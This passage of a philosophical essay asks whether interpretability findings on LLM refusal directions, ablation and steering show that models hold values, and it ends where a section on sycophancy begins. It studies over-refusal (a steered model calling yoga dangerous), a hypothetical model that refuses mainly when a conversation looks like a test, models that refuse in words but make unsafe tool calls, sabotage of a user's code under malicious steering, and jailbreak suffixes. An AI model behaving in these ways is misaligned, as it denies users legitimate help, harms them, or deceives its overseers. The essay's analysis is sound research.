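where each $c_i$ is the strength of one consideration, such as the risk of injury, the illegality of the act or the benefit to the user, and $w_i$ is its weight. Considerations in favour of helping have negative weights. In a bare switch, by contrast, $r$ is 1 if the request contains certain phrases and 0 otherwise. Ablation sets $r$ to 0 in both cases, and refusals stop in both. Since $r$ is a single number however many terms go into it, the simplicity of the direction tells us little about what lies upstream.

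To distinguish the two, researchers would have to change the considerations and observe the effect on $r$ and on the model's choices.

| Test | Result for a bare switch | Result for a convergence point |
|---|---|---|
| Add a fact earlier in the conversation, such as that the medical record contains an error, and keep the wording of the request | $r$ stays the same | $r$ changes if the fact makes the request more or less harmful |
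| Add a consideration in favour of helping, such as the consent of the only person at risk | $r$ stays the same | $r$ falls, by an amount that depends on the weight of the consideration |
| Ablate the model's representation of illegality | Refusals continue as before | Refusals that depend on illegality weaken and others remain |
| Vary the harm in a task where the model must choose between two plans and cannot refuse | Choices stay the same | The considerations behind refusal may also affect the choice |

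Real models may fall between the two columns. A model could react automatically to a few alarming phrases but weigh considerations in less familiar cases, much as a person may flinch at a racial slur in a quotation before noticing why it is there.

Evidence of convergence would not establish that a model has values either. A spam filter may combine a message's sender, links and wording into one score. Changing any of these changes the score, and deleting the score lets every message through. The filter would give the right-hand results on tests like the first three, but it values nothing. The test with two plans is more informative because a filter's cues only produce the score, whereas a person's concern for patients affects many decisions. On Watson's account, the considerations would have to contribute to an overall judgment about what to do. On Bratman's account, we would look for a lasting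 effect on which options the model takes seriously.

### When a mechanism debunks a mental state

The argument from easy removal rests on the common thought that once we have found the mechanism behind a refusal, we no longer need to mention values. Grzankowski and colleagues set two conditions for debunking a mental state in this way. The mechanistic explanation must compete with the mental one, so that accepting the first means rejecting the second, and it must be the better explanation.

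They argue that familiar attempts to debunk the minds of language models often fail on both counts. "It is just multiplying matrices" does not obviously compete with "it is reasoning", just as a description of someone's neurons does not obviously compete with a description of their thoughts. Anyone who thinks it does must either debunk human minds in the same way or explain the difference. The matrix explanation is also uninformative, because it fits whatever the model outputs.

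The refusal direction is a more serious rival to an explanation based on values when it comes to prediction, since researchers can use it to predict when an intervention will produce or prevent a refusal. But the two explanations may not compete. "The model refused because its activation lay far along this direction" and "the model refused because the patient's safety mattered to it" could both be true, if concern for the patient is what moved the activation. They would compete if the activation depended only on wording. We would then expect the model to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous and to grant dangerous ones that sound harmless, and concern for patients would explain neither. Whether a mechanism counts against the claim that a model has values therefore depends on what the mechanism responds to, not on how simple it is.

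Occasional mistakes would not be enough to show that a model responds only to wording. Grzankowski and colleagues distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, which can fall short for other reasons. Models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" partly because they receive the word as a few tokens rather than separate letters. Similarly, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, without noticing that the question should have named Noah. A model that refuses to explain how to kill a computer process may have made a similar mistake, which would tell us little about how it treats requests it has understood.

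Some evidence for values is easier to debunk. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a model's reports of conscious experience are a plausible case of real competition, because the many such reports in its training text are enough to explain why the model produces them. The same probably applies to the moral reasons a model gives when it refuses. Human writing is full of such reasons, so a model could reproduce them even if they had nothing to do with the refusal.

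Grzankowski and colleagues defend a modest view, on which they are willing to attribute beliefs and desires to language models under undemanding definitions such as Fodor's. They hold that a state meeting such a definition is genuinely mental even if it lacks much of what accompanies belief or desire in humans. They are more cautious about consciousness, rational deliberation and moral agency, which they think tend to require a richly integrated mind. They do not say whether valuing requires one too. If valuing requires only a state that represents harm and leads the model to treat harm as a reason, a convergence point with the right inputs might be part of that state. On Scheffler's account, the model would also need something like dismay when the harm happens anyway.

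## The case that values depend on behaviour, whatever the internal mechanism

One tradition in philosophy holds that what a creature wants depends on what it does and would do. On this view, aliens without anything like a brain could want food or company if they acted in the right ways. If valuing works like this too, no direction inside a model could settle by itself whether the model has values. People who take a refusal direction as evidence that a model has values, and people who take it as evidence against, both expect to find the answer inside the model.

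### Desire as a pattern in behaviour

According to dispositionalism, to want something is to be disposed to act in certain ways. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Robert Stalnaker's version, in which someone who desires an outcome is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if their beliefs were true. Stalnaker defines belief in terms of desire in the same way, so a single act doesn't show what someone believes or what they want. For example, a model that refuses to forge a medical record might want to protect the patient or to obey the law. To tell which, we would need to know what it does when a forgery would be legal but dangerous, or illegal but harmless.

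Narrow dispositionalism counts only dispositions to act and to move from one mental state to another. It is so popular that Timothy Schroeder, who rejects it, calls it the standard theory of desire. Wide dispositionalism adds dispositions to have conscious experiences. On the hedonic theory, for example, wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened, so a model without feelings would have no desires. Eric Schwitzgebel's wide account of belief allows for borderline believers, which behave and think in the right ways but lack the experiences. A model could perhaps be a borderline valuer in this sense.

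Interpretationism puts the emphasis on explanation. On the definition that Lederman and Mahowald give in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The view, they write, "does not require that a system have particular internal correlates", such as a particular neuron. They judge an explanation by three criteria taken together:

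- accuracy: its predictions are mostly right;
- power: it makes predictions in a wide range of circumstances that we can specify independently;
- tractability: its predictions are easy to work out.

If we say that a woman bought coffee because she wanted some, we can predict that she will stop after a few cups and may want more tomorrow, which nobody could work out from the physics of her atoms. We could also say that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground, but this doesn't help us predict anything, because we have no independent way to tell when the apple wants to fall.

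The same criteria apply to valuing. We can predict what a spell-checker will flag from its word list as easily as from the hypothesis that it cares about spelling, and the word list also lets us predict that it will miss "form" typed for "from". Saying that a model values patients' safety would be justified only if it helped us predict much besides refusals, such as unprompted warnings and choices between plans.

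Lederman and Mahowald think interpretationists already have a case for attributing beliefs and desires to language models. If a model is told that Lu is a professor of French history, it may add that Lu holds office hours and reads French. A full explanation would involve the training data and billions of weights, but the hypothesis that the model believes Lu is a professor gives most of the same predictions more simply. Some inconsistency is tolerable, as slips of the tongue are in humans. But if a model contradicted itself on every subject, interpretationists would conclude that it had no beliefs.

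Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend a bolder argument, which Millière and Buckner summarise in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026). Cappelen and Dever start from the fact that we ordinarily and reliably say that chatbots answer questions. Answering presupposes beliefs and intentions, so, they argue, whatever justifies us in saying that chatbots answer also justifies us in attributing beliefs and intentions to them. One could argue in the same way from the fact that models refuse requests. But people also say that a card reader refused their card, so ordinary speech seems too loose to support the argument on its own.

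### Whether such desires are real

Simon Goldstein has answered the objection that all of this shows only that models behave as if they had desires. He was commenting on pauldfr, the newsletter of the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx, who had distinguished "as-if" mental states, which we attribute because they make sense of behaviour, from functional states, which are inner causes that drive it. Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend a view they call objective interpretationism in a paper on what ChatGPT wants. As Goldstein explained it, tectonic plates exist if and only if they belong to the best theory of geology, and they belong to it if and only if they help to explain the geological data. In psychology the data are behaviour, so beliefs and desires exist if they belong to the best theory of behaviour, whether or not the system has structured internal representations. Nobody calls tectonic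 plates "as-if" objects, and Goldstein sees no more reason to call desires "as-if" states.

De Font-Reaulx replied that geologists conclude that plates exist as units with causal powers, not only that there is a useful pattern, and that this is why plates seem to be more than useful fictions. He was unsure whether the same inference works for mental states when nobody posits an internal representation.

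The comparison between desires and tectonic plates seems weak here. Geologists would stop believing in plates if drilling showed that the crust wasn't divided into them, but Goldstein would still attribute desires to a model even if researchers found no separate state for each one. A recession may be a closer comparison, because it is real and explains why shops close, although nobody expects to find it in any one place in the economy.

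David Chalmers avoids the dispute by introducing a new term, "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as showing the corresponding belief, "according to an appropriate interpretation scheme" (*What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, quoted in Congdon 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). He defines quasi-desires the same way. Interpretationists define belief itself like this, but Chalmers is only defining a new term, not offering a theory of belief.

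Chalmers therefore uses the prefix "quasi-" without granting that models lack real beliefs. He does grant that interpretationism is very controversial and that most philosophers do not think the right behaviour is enough for belief. The announcement of his *Selfridge Lecture* at Lehigh University, on the same subject, describes the systems we talk to as "at least quasi-agents". He also considers quasi-states easy to have. A Roomba vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape and quasi-desires to cover it. So the claim that a model quasi-values patients' safety may be true and useful for predicting what it will do, but it leaves open whether patients matter to the model.

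Congdon thinks quasi-desires are too easy to attribute, since even ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. Lederman and Mahowald would not attribute a desire to ELIZA. They argue that treating it as a lookup table explains its behaviour better, because this predicts its mistakes as well as its successes. An "appropriate" scheme of interpretation might include the same comparison with rival explanations, in which case ELIZA would have no quasi-desires either.

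Congdon's other objection is harder to answer. If a user tells a model to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs reverse at once, and Congdon thinks that something so easily reversed is a prediction about the context rather than a psychological state. An interpretationist could reply that the model is only playing a part, like an actor who plays a poisoner but does not poison the cast. This reply depends on whether a model playing a villain only writes villainous lines or also does real damage when it has the tools. If it does real damage, the claim that it values people's safety is hard to defend on any view that treats behaviour as evidence of values.

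### What follows for a refusal direction

If two models would behave identically in every possible conversation, an interpretationist must say that they value exactly the same things. This holds even if all of one model's refusals pass through a single direction, while the other's depend on thousands of scattered mechanisms with nothing in common. On this view, having such a simple mechanism neither adds to the first model's values nor takes any away.

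Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, defends a similar distinction for people. He argues that a person can have a belief of the kind we attribute to each other in everyday life without having the inner state that some cognitive scientists call a belief, and vice versa, much as the colours we see don't correspond exactly to the physical properties of surfaces. He recommends interpretationism only for everyday beliefs. On such a view, finding a refusal direction could be a discovery about a model's internal mechanism without being a discovery about its values.

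Ablation can still change what a model values, but only by changing what it does. If a model will write any defamatory article after ablation, it no longer has whatever value its refusals expressed, and retraining that led to the same behaviour would have removed that value too. The unaltered model still has the value, provided that interpretationists limit which possible circumstances count. A natural limit is to include changes to the system's situation (the requests, the facts, the incentives) but exclude changes to the system itself.

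Given that limit, jailbreaks are stronger evidence than ablation against the claim that a model holds a particular value. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's refusals, and it changes only the text the model receives. If adding a string of nonsense to the end of a request reliably makes a model help with a forgery, that help is part of the model's own pattern of behaviour and counts against the hypothesis that the model values patients' safety.

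A refusal direction might also threaten the attribution of values by offering a better explanation of the model's behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald doubt that research on the insides of models will do this, because it produces explanations more like those of neuroscience, which are accurate but hard to use. The refusal direction is a difficult case for their view, since a single number predicts whether the model will refuse. But getting the number requires running the model on the request, so it is little help in predicting beforehand which requests the model will refuse. It also doesn't predict the model's warnings or its choices between plans. If those fit a concern for patients, the hypothesis that the model has this concern explains more than the direction does. The direction may be a sufficient explanation if the model does nothing but refuse.

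### Block's lookup machine

Ned Block made the best-known objection to judging minds by behaviour in 1981. He imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up the user's words in a giant database of all possible exchanges and sending back the stored reply. Millière and Buckner present the machine as a counterexample to the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. Block's machine would refuse to help with a forgery, explain why and sound troubled if the user went ahead, because somebody had stored those replies. It seems absurd to say that the machine values anything, and if it doesn't, behaving as though it has values is not enough to have them.

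The reply that worked for ELIZA fails for Block's machine, because ELIZA makes mistakes that the lookup-table explanation predicts and Block's machine is designed to make none. Its table is also too large to be a tractable explanation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible strings of just 100 tokens. Even if only a tiny fraction of them made sense, nobody could use the table to predict a reply, while treating the machine as a person with beliefs would predict its replies very well. The machine therefore has beliefs and desires by the three criteria.

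An interpretationist can accept this result and attribute the contrary intuition to the strangeness of a machine that nobody could build. A less counterintuitive reply is to add a condition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report William Child's distinction between pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable as having certain beliefs is enough for having them, and supplemented interpretationism, on which it is enough only when certain background conditions hold. One such condition could be that the system does not simply retrieve ready-made replies.

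The added condition saves the view, but it makes the inner mechanism matter a little. It would rule out Block's machine without ruling out a model whose refusals pass through one direction. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not literally lookup machines, since they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. A model also computes a position along its refusal direction for requests that nobody has made before.

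Other interpreters use facts about a subject's internal workings as well as its behaviour. Chalmers contrasts Donald Davidson, who allowed an interpreter to use only behaviour, with David Lewis, who asked how to work out what a man called Karl believes and desires from all the physical facts about him. Purely behavioural programmes have gradually lost favour to ones like Lewis's. Someone who follows Lewis can treat a refusal direction as one fact among many and look for the interpretation that makes most sense of them all.

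### Internal findings as indirect evidence

Even a strict follower of Davidson can use research on models' internals. On this view, a system's values depend on how it would behave in countless situations, and researchers observe only a few of them. Internal findings can help predict its behaviour in the others.

A model that continues "The keys" with "are" might be matching the verb to its subject or to the nearest noun. The two rules give different verbs after "The keys to the cabinet", where the nearest noun is singular. Millière and Buckner describe how researchers could also investigate a mistake, such as giving a singular subject a plural verb, by examining the model's internal activity. If a probe classifies the subject as plural, and shifting the activation towards "singular" corrects the verb, the model was probably following the right rule with the wrong information. The same method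 could show whether a model that refuses a harmless request has misjudged the harm or is reacting to something else.

A hypothetical case about refusal shows how useful such evidence might be. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests in safety tests. It may refuse because the requests are harmful, in which case it will refuse them anywhere, or because the conversations look like tests. The results fit both hypotheses, because every conversation so far has been a test. Suppose researchers then find a direction that tracks whether a conversation looks like a test, and refusals fall to 40% when they ablate it.

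Call this result E. If T is true, such a fall is fairly likely, say 0.6. If H is true it is unlikely but possible, say 0.1, since the ablation might also have damaged the model's ability to recognise harm. If the two hypotheses were equally probable before, then

$$\frac{P(T \mid E)}{P(H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid T)}{P(E \mid H)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(H)} = \frac{0.6}{0.1} \times 1 = 6$$

and T now has a probability of 6/7, or about 86%. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is what an interpretationist needs. The finding counts against the value because it predicts that the model will help with harmful requests in ordinary use. If researchers then watched ordinary use and saw refusals at the old rate, including in conversations that looked nothing like tests, an interpretationist would go back to H, whatever the ablation had shown.

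In one real experiment, this kind of check on further behaviour showed that an edit to a language model had changed something narrower than a belief. Chalmers describes how researchers edited a middle layer of the model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model even advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which looks like acting on a new belief. But when researchers gave it the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower".

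*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that current probes cannot detect some distinctions, such as the one between believing something and accepting it, in Michael Bratman's sense of treating it as good enough to act on. During a trial, a barrister may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances change with the practical stakes. A probe trained on labelled sentences would probably respond to both in the same way. Friedman and Duede suspect that desires raise the same difficulty, so even perfect access to a model's internals might be neither necessary nor sufficient for finding out what it wants.

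Similarly, a model that works for a hospital might seem to value patients but protect them only because its instructions make that part of the job. Its refusal direction could be equally active whether or not it valued them. To find out, researchers would have to move the model to a job where nobody had mentioned patients and see whether it still took account of them.

De Font-Reaulx doubts that steering results explain much when the behaviour is so clearly tied to the meaning of the activated vector, even though steering, unlike probing, changes what the model does. He accepts that personas or other inner states might drive a model's behaviour. The evidence would be stronger if a model steered towards malice stayed polite but left a fault in a user's code, having worked out that the fault would get the user fired. A desire to hurt her would explain that behaviour, while the meaning of the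 vector alone would not.

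## Whether refusal has one internal cause or several

In June 2024, Arditi and colleagues claimed, based on experiments, that one direction controls refusal. People who interpret that direction as a desire and those who interpret it as a switch both rely on this claim. Later experiments have found many directions that affect refusal, but refusal could still have a single internal cause.

### The single-direction result

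Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They tested each model's direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions not used to find it. Across the 13 models, removing the direction reduced refusals of harmful instructions, and adding it produced refusals of harmless ones.

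The steered Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga. It justified the refusal with an invented danger, that the poses strain the body, and advised people not to try them without proper guidance.

Removing the direction had few side effects on standard tests. In all but two of the models, scores for general knowledge, science and school mathematics stayed within the margin of error. Scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Gemma 7B's score, for example, fell from 47.1% to 44.7%. Arditi and colleagues point out that the test's questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation are close to topics that models refuse. In preliminary checks, they found no change in the models' personality in conversation.

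"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" leaves open what the direction represents. The direction is named for its effect, and it might represent harm, danger, or something with no simple name. The paper describes its work as an existence proof and warns that the findings might not hold for larger models or the best proprietary ones.

### Cones of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for other directions with the same effect. Adding more of a direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to stop refusals of harmful requests without changing the answers to harmless ones. On average, these directions lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less than the difference-in-means direction, which comes from comparing average activations. Some of the earlier loss therefore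 probably came from an imprecise direction rather than a tie between refusal and truthfulness.

They then searched for whole regions in which every direction worked. If $b_1, \dots, b_N$ are perpendicular directions, the region consists of every mixture

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

in which at least one weight is above zero. With two directions this is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. Wollschläger and colleagues call such a region a concept cone when all its directions control the same behaviour. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, although the weakest directions worked less well as the number of dimensions grew.

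Refusal could have a single cause even if a cone of directions affects it, because each direction in the cone might overlap with one underlying direction, $c$. Similarly, a door can be opened by pushing it at many angles, because each push has some component in the direction the door moves.

But there is a limit to how much perpendicular directions can all overlap with a single underlying direction $c$. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. The squares of the cosines between $c$ and $N$ perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at least one of the squares is $1/N$ or less. Removing the direction with the smallest overlap therefore leaves at least $1 - 1/N$ of $c$'s squared length, which is 50% for a two-dimensional cone and 80% for a five-dimensional one. If removing any one of five perpendicular directions eliminated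 refusal, a single underlying direction would be a poor explanation. Removing the weakest directions in the larger cones has a much smaller effect, so the cones are only some evidence for more than one cause, and a five-dimensional cone does not necessarily imply five causes.

Within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported cones of higher dimension. This may only be because their activations have more dimensions (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model). If the trend continues, a single direction may describe refusal less well in today's largest models than in the models of 2024. Experiments from 2026 do little to settle this, because they mostly use models of 1 to 20 billion parameters, many released in 2024.

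### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

The directions that define a cone are orthogonal (perpendicular), so removing one leaves an activation's position along the others unchanged. This holds only at the layer where the removal happens, because later layers can mix the directions. Suppose an activation's positions along two of the directions are (3, 2), and the next layer adds half of the first number to the second. The result is normally (3, 3.5). If a researcher removes the first direction before that layer, the activation becomes (0, 2) and the layer has nothing to add, so the second number is 2 instead of 3.5.

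Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in Gemma 2 2B. They took the difference-in-means direction and a second refusal direction perpendicular to it, and found that removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter test. Two directions $u$ and $v$ are representationally independent if, at every layer $l$,

$$\cos(x^{(l)}, u) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-v}, u) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(x^{(l)}, v) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-u}, v)$$

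where $x^{(l)}$ is the ordinary activation and $x^{(l)}_{-v}$ is the activation when $v$ has been missing from every layer so far. In other words, removing one direction must not change how strongly the model expresses the other anywhere in the network.

They found several directions that nearly met this condition and still controlled refusal, though each new one was less effective than the last. Removing several together suppressed refusal more than removing one. They also found text that lowered a model's activity along one of these directions, which suggests that the direction responds to ordinary input and is not merely something an experimenter can exploit. They conclude that several distinct mechanisms produce refusal.

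The mechanisms might still feed into a shared later stage, in which case suppressing one could weaken refusal without affecting the other. A representationalist would also want the independent directions to correspond to different reasons for refusing, but they don't clearly do so. Wollschläger and colleagues used the same target responses to search for each direction, and they acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

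### Eleven kinds of non-compliance

Models also decline requests that aren't harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of non-compliance in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Some of the requests involved hate speech, crime or other unsafe content. Others were incomplete, had no determinate answer, asked for something the model could not do, or treated it as a person. One set was harmless but sounded dangerous.

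For each kind of request, the researchers computed a direction as the difference in means between 32 requests that the model should decline and 32 that it should answer. In Gemma, the cosines between these directions were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Hate speech and help with crimes had nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.92, while the main safety direction and the one for incomplete requests were almost perpendicular, at 0.13. Noise does not explain these differences, since directions computed from different samples of the same kind had average cosines above 0.95.

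Steering, however, gave nearly the same result with every direction. As its strength increased, the models refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, with a similar trade-off between the two across directions. At the reported strengths, Gemma refused at least 92% of both kinds of request with each of its 11 directions. The main exception was Qwen's direction for incomplete requests, which left the refusal rate unchanged at about 50%.

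The directions differed more in the kind of refusal they produced. The researchers asked steered models how to steal money from an old lady. A model steered towards "treats the model as a person" replied that it was an AI and could not act in the real world, while one steered towards "incomplete request" replied that it did not understand. Under the main safety direction, the reply was that stealing is illegal and immoral. Gemma cited safety or ethics in every refusal under the main safety direction, and its own limits in every refusal under "treats the model as a person". The pattern was weaker in Llama.

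Removing a safety direction separated the kinds more clearly. The table gives the share of requests each model still refused afterwards, for six of the 11 kinds.

| Kind of request | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Help with crimes | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Treats the model as a person | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Has no determinate answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Asks for something the model cannot do | 45% | 38% | 28% |
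| Incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |

Joad and colleagues chose these requests because the unaltered Gemma had refused them, so we cannot tell from the figures for Llama and Qwen how much removing the safety direction lowered their refusals. The split between safety refusals and other refusals is also imperfect, since Llama still refused 43% of one further set of unsafe requests. In Gemma, at least, refusals unrelated to safety seem to depend partly on something other than the safety direction.

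The researchers also used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were more often active when a model refused. In Gemma's middle layer, any two of the 11 kinds of refusal shared between 767 and 977 of their top 1,000 features, and each kind had between 1 and 87 unique features. The shared features included ones for illicit content and disinformation, and the specialised ones included features for requests to draw pictures or predict the future. Joad and colleagues describe this as a shared core with a tail of specialised features. The core may be smaller than it looks, because ten of the 11 kinds were compared with the same pool of harmless requests, and some shared features may reflect peculiarities of that pool.

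### How one control can have many parts

A simple model explains how steering can look the same for every direction although removal does not. Let $c$ be the shared core and let $s_i$ be the part that is specific to refusals of kind $i$. Suppose that all these parts have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so that the direction for kind $i$ is

$$d_i = c + s_i$$

Any two such directions have a cosine of ½, in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues found. Suppose a model refuses whenever the activation contains enough of $c$, and $s_i$ affects only the wording. Adding any $d_i$ to the activation for a harmless request adds the same amount of $c$, so all the directions produce refusals equally well, but in different styles.

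Removal works differently. If the activation for a request of kind $j$ is $d_j$, removing the direction of a different kind $i$ gives

$$d_j - \tfrac{1}{2}d_i = \tfrac{1}{2}c + s_j - \tfrac{1}{2}s_i$$

Half of the core remains, which may or may not be enough to make the model refuse. Removing the request's own direction leaves nothing. Real activations are far less tidy, but the example shows that refusal can have a single control even when the activity behind each refusal has several parts.

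In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) tested the part that affects wording. They compared Gemma 2 9B's refusals of harmful requests with its refusals to disclose its own instructions, and found that the directions for the two were about 75 degrees apart. They added the harm direction when the model was asked for its instructions, which it already refused to disclose. It still refused, but words about danger, harm and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same strength had no such effect. For example, when asked for its safety guidelines, the steered model said it would not assist in illegal or harmful activities.

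When Khindkar and Povarova strengthened features linked to harm, the model described learning Spanish as "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". If the direction promotes words about danger as well as refusal, Gemma could have called yoga dangerous in its refusal without first judging it so. The experiment does not rule out a misjudgement, since a direction that represents harm would also promote words about harm. It also used only ten requests at each strength.

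Removing features separated the two kinds of refusal in a similar way. Removing the features for harm cut the model's refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55%, but it still refused every request for its instructions. When the other set was removed instead, the model refused 95% of harmful requests and 35% of requests for its instructions. But in a later layer, removing the harm features weakened both kinds of refusal. Khindkar and Povarova favour two separate circuits, but their late-layer result also fits circuits that partly share a final stage.

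### Refusing on instruction

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found that removing the directions behind refusals of harmful requests had little effect on models instructed to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion. This suggests that the refusal direction is not simply a command to say no, since removing such a command should stop every sort of refusal. They also measured how many directions it takes to produce and suppress each kind of refusal reliably, stopping when more directions brought little improvement. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, refusals of harmful requests needed only one direction, and any of several worked about equally well. For refusals on instruction, even five were not enough.

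The finding makes the safety direction look more like part of a response to harmful requests in particular than a final command to refuse. That helps the representationalist, who needs a state with content and not just a push towards certain words. But Wang and colleagues derived the safety directions from requests and the general ones from written refusals and answers, so the second method may simply have found poorer directions. Removing the general directions also made Qwen's writing less coherent.

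Mistaken refusals may also be more complex than correct ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that it takes more directions to account for 80% of the variation in a model's activations when the model mistakenly refuses harmless requests than when it refuses harmful ones. A model may therefore be doing something different when it refuses to explain how to kill a computer process than when it refuses to help a poisoner. If so, the mistake would be weak evidence that both refusals are reflexes.

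### Where the compactness comes from

Compact refusal may owe something to repetitive training examples. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, points out that many of the refusals used in training begin in the same way, often with "I'm sorry". Learning to produce the same first word for thousands of different requests pushes their activations in much the same direction. A measure called stable rank expresses roughly how many directions share the work. For the first words themselves it is

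$$\frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

where $f_k$ is the share of refusals that begin with word $k$. If every refusal begins with the same word the value is 1, and if 16 openings are equally common it is 16.

Labunets trained versions of a one-billion-parameter model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, with refusals that began in 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different ways. Labunets compared the versions at the point where each first refused about 60% of the time. With more varied openings, the activity behind refusal spread over more directions, and removing a single direction suppressed refusal less. The questions were the same in every version, so they can't explain the difference, but the model was small and the effect may be weaker in larger ones.

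Compactness is a poor guide to what a model values if the opening words of its refusals can change how compact the refusal direction is. Replacing some of the "I'm sorry"s in the training data with "Unfortunately" is no reason to think the model cares more about patients. So the representationalist can't infer from a compact direction that training has created a discrete desire, nor can the sceptic infer from its easy removal that the model lacks one. Both need to know what feeds into the direction and what else depends on it.

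### What feeds into refusal, and what depends on it

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) traced the sources of the refusal signal in OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The most influential attention head, one of the many small units that make up the attention modules, supplied only about 12% of the signal from those modules. It took 67 heads to account for 80%. The heads write into a narrow channel with roughly 15 effective dimensions, at the last token before the reply. This fits the convergence-point reply to the argument from easy removal, which predicts many contributors to one narrow output, although the 67 heads could all be passing on the same simple cue.

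The sceptic's argument also requires that removing refusal leave related attitudes unchanged, and Reblitz-Richardson found that models differ in this respect. Removing OLMo's refusal direction lowered its refusal rate from 25% to zero but hardly changed its accuracy in judging whether actions were right or wrong, which fell from 75% to 73%. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the refusal direction lowered that accuracy from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left it at about 75%.

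Llama's refusals therefore seem to have some connection to its moral judgement, while OLMo's seem to have little. This could be because each model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, and the two representations are connected differently in each model. But lower accuracy alone doesn't show that Llama lost a value, since the model may only be confused. A person who stopped caring about cruelty would become more lenient about it in particular, so researchers would have to check whether Llama mostly erred by excusing harm.

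Reblitz-Richardson also studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. When its reasoning began with an analysis that made a harmless request look sinister, the model refused all seven requests tested. An analysis that excused a request sometimes led it to comply. This suggests that refusal depends on the argument and is not just a reflex, but seven requests are very few, and a model might follow whatever analysis it finds in its own reasoning without caring about the harm.

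### Refusing in words and in actions

For an interpretationist, the number of causes matters only as evidence of how a model will behave in untested situations, such as when it can act as well as talk.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) examined models that can call tools, which are programs that carry out actions for them. Some models refuse a request in conversation but carry out a similar one when they have a tool for it. In every model tested, weaker activity along the refusal direction predicted unsafe tool calls. In a random pair of one unsafe call and one safe response, the unsafe call had the weaker activity 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model. But changing the activity only partly changed whether the model acted, so refusing to act seems to depend on more than the direction the researchers found.

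The same experiments cast doubt on how general the original result is, even for conversation. Removing the direction made Command-R refuse fewer harmful requests. It had the same but weaker effect on Mistral and Llama, while Qwen and Gemma refused more. Adding the direction made Qwen and Llama refuse harmless requests but had no effect on Mistral or Gemma. Arditi and colleagues had found consistent effects in earlier Qwen and Gemma models. A different choice of direction might explain part of the disagreement.

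For an interpretationist, the tool calls matter more than the dispute about directions. Suppose a hospital's model declines to explain how to falsify a patient's record but falsifies it when given access to the database. The claim that it values patients' safety would predict what it says but not what it does. A representationalist could still say that the model has this value but fails to act on it, like a person with a weak will. To support that reading, researchers would need to show that while the model changes the record, it represents the harm and treats it as a reason against changing it.

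## Whether sycophancy is a single internal trait

Sycophancy covers a wider range of behaviour than refusal. A model may endorse a false claim, praise weak work, or abandon a right answer because the user objected. If a person did all three, we would look for a common motive, such as wanting approval, wanting the other person to feel pleased, or wanting to avoid conflict.

If a model had one of these desires, the three behaviours should tend to increase and decrease together. A model that wanted approval more would agree more, praise more and back down sooner. A desire to avoid conflict is less likely to increase praise, because people can avoid conflict without complimenting anyone. Each desire also concerns the user's reaction, so it should have less influence on answers the user will never see.

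### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether agreement and praise share a representation. They built short exchanges from templates, in which a user states a belief and the model answers. For the question "What is 18 − 12?", there are four cases:

| User's claim | Model's answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
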